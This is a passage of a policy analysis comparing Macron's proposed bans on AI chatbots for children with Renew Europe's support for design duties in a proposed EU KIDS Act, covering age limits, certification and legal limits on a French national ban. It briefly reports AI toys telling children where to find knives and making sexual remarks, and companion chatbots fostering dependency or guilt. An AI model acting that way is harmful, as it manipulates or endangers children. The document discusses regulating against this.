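Article 14 of the KIDS Act already includes bans on features, in its rules on simulated relationships and memory. So if Macron only wants to ban manipulative behaviour, France can support the Commission's proposal and ask for clearer wording. He needs a different law only if he wants to ban whole products or set an age limit.

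Campaigners for children have also focused on design features and safety checks. Save the Children belongs to an international coalition that wants companies to prove a system is safe before releasing it, and wants to prohibit manipulative design that encourages engagement and dependency. Neither measure requires a complete ban on chatbots for children.

A product ban makes the most sense when the risky feature is the whole product. Suppose a company sells a teddy bear that tells a four-year-old it loves her and cries when she puts it away. She may be too young to understand that the bear feels nothing, and a warning on the box won't help her. If the company can remove the crying, a feature ban is enough. If the bear also makes dangerous suggestions that the company can't reliably prevent, a ban on selling it to young children is reasonable until the company can prevent them. Le Courrier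 reports that the French experts cite tests in which AI toys said where to find knives and made sexual remarks.

Banning a homework assistant that sometimes gets too friendly would be excessive, because the company could remove the friendliness and keep the homework help.

### How the two positions differ

Macron answered questions in an interview, while Renew Europe's statement is mostly about a seminar, so neither is a complete policy. The main differences are still fairly clear:

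| | Macron | Renew Europe |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A use that puts children's mental health at risk | Features likely to create dependency, and behaviour that appears over weeks of conversation |
| Instrument | Bans, European regulation and a voluntary charter | The design duties in the proposed KIDS Act, plus its MEPs' demands for tests and explanations |
| Timing | Mostly before children get access | Before release, and after weeks of use |
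| Who must act | Lawmakers, and companies that submit to checks | Mainly companies |
| Redress for families | Not mentioned in his reported remarks | An open question |

Macron and Renew Europe agree that companies, rather than parents, should check products before children use them. The group had already supported this in September, when the Parliament asked for dedicated pre-release reviews of how AI products affect children.

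Macron and McNamara may disagree about what happens after a chatbot is checked. McNamara wants people in the company to explain what they tested and what they did about the risks. A company could explain a poor result and still release its chatbot, unless another rule stopped it. Macron announced certification, which would normally mean that someone with authority sets a standard and can refuse permission. The charter sets no standard and gives no one the power to refuse, so on paper the companies have accepted less than he announced.

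Cifrová Ostrihoňová's demand addresses a weakness in his plan. A chatbot could pass a two-hour examination and begin making a child feel guilty two months later, after an update or many evenings of conversation. Certification would have to include long simulated conversations and lapse when the company substantially changes the model. Otherwise parents might trust a certificate that no longer describes the chatbot their child uses.

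Macron's position addresses a weakness in hers, because she doesn't say what should happen to a chatbot that fails her tests. If a company can't stop its characters from acting clingy toward children, banning it from offering them to children is an obvious answer.

Neither approach offers much to a family whose child has already become ill. A ban, like a breach of Article 14, might help them prove a defect, but they would still have to prove what caused the illness.

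#### Is there a link through Macron's party?

Macron's party, Renaissance, belongs to Renew Europe, but there is no public evidence that the two announcements were planned together. The group's statement doesn't mention Macron, and the AFP report of his interview doesn't mention the group.

The timing has other explanations. The Paris Peace Forum fell on 10 and 11 November, which explains the date of the interview. The seminar seems to have come out of discussions between McNamara and the AI Accountability Lab that had begun by July. The interview and the seminar both took place while the Commission was collecting feedback on the KIDS Act.

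Having Macron's party, Renaissance, as a member doesn't oblige Renew Europe to adopt his policy. Neither of the two MEPs in the statement belongs to Renaissance. The Renaissance MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, who wants a common "digital age of majority", is closer to Macron's campaign to keep under-15s off certain social networks. The group's members therefore have different priorities, and it may have to choose between them when it negotiates the KIDS Act.

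### The Parliament's minimum age of 16

The Parliament has already called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, in a non-binding resolution of November 2025. Children aged 13 to 15 could have access with a parent's consent. The overall result doesn't show how each group voted, but Renew Europe's response, with its headline about the Parliament pushing back against Big Tech, suggests that most of the group's members were in favour.

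The Commission didn't follow this in the KIDS Act. It proposed age limits for social media but no minimum age for chatbots. Children under 13 would need a parent to enable access, and from 13 they could use a chatbot without permission. Renew Europe's November statement doesn't ask to restore the limit of 16.

The resolution would require 14-year-olds to get a parent's permission to use Replika. The Commission's proposal wouldn't, but it would change how Replika behaves towards them. The resolution's age limit wouldn't affect 17-year-olds, while Article 14 would protect them until they turn 18.

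The resolution's category of AI companions is also narrow, since a company could argue that ChatGPT isn't one. A 15-year-old who can't open Replika may tell ChatGPT what she would have told Replika, and an age limit that left out general chatbots wouldn't prevent that. Including them would take away a tool that many children use for school.

How well parental consent protects children depends on what their parents know. Garcia said in her lawsuit that she would have kept her son off Character.AI had she known of the dangers. A consent form would have given her a chance to refuse, an advantage over the rules at the time. But a parent who sees a cheerful description and an age rating of 12 may well agree. The half-page test summary described earlier would make parents' consent better informed.

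The best argument for an age limit is that it is simpler than Article 14. A regulator can test whether an app admits a user who says she is 12, and doesn't have to decide what emotional dependency means. An age limit would also protect young children while researchers work out which features are dangerous. For companion chatbots, a limit for the youngest children combined with Article 14 for everyone under 18 would probably protect children better than either rule alone. The case for barring 15-year-olds is weaker because they may benefit more and are better able to get around the rule.

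### Objections to bans

One objection to bans is that children would lose something useful. OpenAI writes in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) that AI can help young people understand a difficult concept or practise a language. OpenAI benefits from having young users, but the point is still true, and Le Courrier reports that the French experts also found benefits for isolated people and disabled pupils. This is a strong objection to banning general chatbots but a weak one to banning a feature, because a pupil learning French doesn't need the chatbot to say that it will be lonely.

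**Children would move to worse apps.** Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a companion app and it makes 1% of them ill in a year, or 1,000 people. A ban persuades 60,000 to stop, and the other 40,000 switch to an app from a company that ignores EU law. If the second app is equally risky, 400 become ill. If it is 2.5 times as risky, the number is

40,000 × 2.5% = 1,000,

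and the ban has achieved nothing. In general, the ban reduces illness only if the share who switch, multiplied by how much riskier the new app is, comes to less than 1.

Lawmakers should also compare the ban with removing the app's worst features. If that would halve the risk, only 500 teenagers would become ill and all 100,000 could keep the app. A ban would do at least as well only if the second app were at most 1.25 times as risky. Supporters of a ban can reply that a 10-year-old is much less likely than a 16-year-old to find a foreign app, and that governments can ask app stores to remove it. Both points strengthen the case for a ban for younger children.

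One objection to an age limit is that companies would have to check everyone's age. A feature ban can avoid this if the company removes the feature for all users. The objection matters less now that, under the KIDS Act, companies are already expected to use age assurance if they want their chatbots to treat some users as adults.

An age limit might lead companies to stop making their products safer for children. If the law bars under-16s from an app, its maker may see no reason to test it with simulated 14-year-olds, even though some 14-year-olds will still use it. Lawmakers can prevent this by applying the design duties even where an age limit exists.

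Insufficient evidence is a fair objection to a permanent ban on all AI companions. But researchers can't ethically expose children to a suspected danger for years to get better evidence, and a company that profits from the product is better placed than parents to pay for the research. For products aimed at very young children, a temporary ban with a review date would be a sensible compromise, because it gives the maker a reason to produce the evidence.

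### Could France ban alone?

The first of several obstacles France would face is that it would have to send its draft law to the Commission before passing it. The Commission could then cite the KIDS Act to impose a twelve-month wait, as it did with Austria's draft on social media. If France submitted a chatbot ban in January 2027, it might be unable to adopt it before January 2028. If it skipped the procedure, courts could refuse to apply the ban to companies. France's wait for its social media rules is over, but a new chatbot ban could face a separate one.

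The second obstacle is that an online service is mainly subject to the law of the EU country where it is established. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state can't impose general obligations on a whole category of online services established elsewhere in the EU. A member state can restrict a particular service to protect minors, but normally only after asking the home country to act and informing the Commission. This rule doesn't protect companies with no establishment in the EU, so France may have more freedom to act against a small American companion app than against ChatGPT.

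The AI Act also limits national bans, since one of its aims is to stop member states from restricting the marketing and use of AI systems unless the act allows it. A French court would have to decide whether a ban on AI companions for children conflicts with this aim or regulates something else.

France could still act under existing EU law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The French authority has the same powers under the GDPR. Such an order doesn't require a new law, but it applies to one company and depends on a breach of data protection law, so it is much narrower than what Macron described. France can also decide which chatbots its state schools use.

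Once the KIDS Act becomes law, France won't be able to apply national rules that conflict with it. Whether stricter rules would conflict depends on the final text. EU regulations sometimes leave such choices to member countries. The GDPR, for example, sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, but lets countries choose an age as low as 13, and France chose 15. The Parliament and the Council could similarly let each country set its own minimum age for AI companions. That would respect national differences, but companies would have to apply different ages in different countries.

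Macron says he wants European regulation, which is the more promising route given these limits. France would need allies, since passing a law in the Council usually requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The law would also need a majority in the Parliament, where Renew Europe's support would help. Macron's term ends in May 2027, so another president may be in office when the governments vote.
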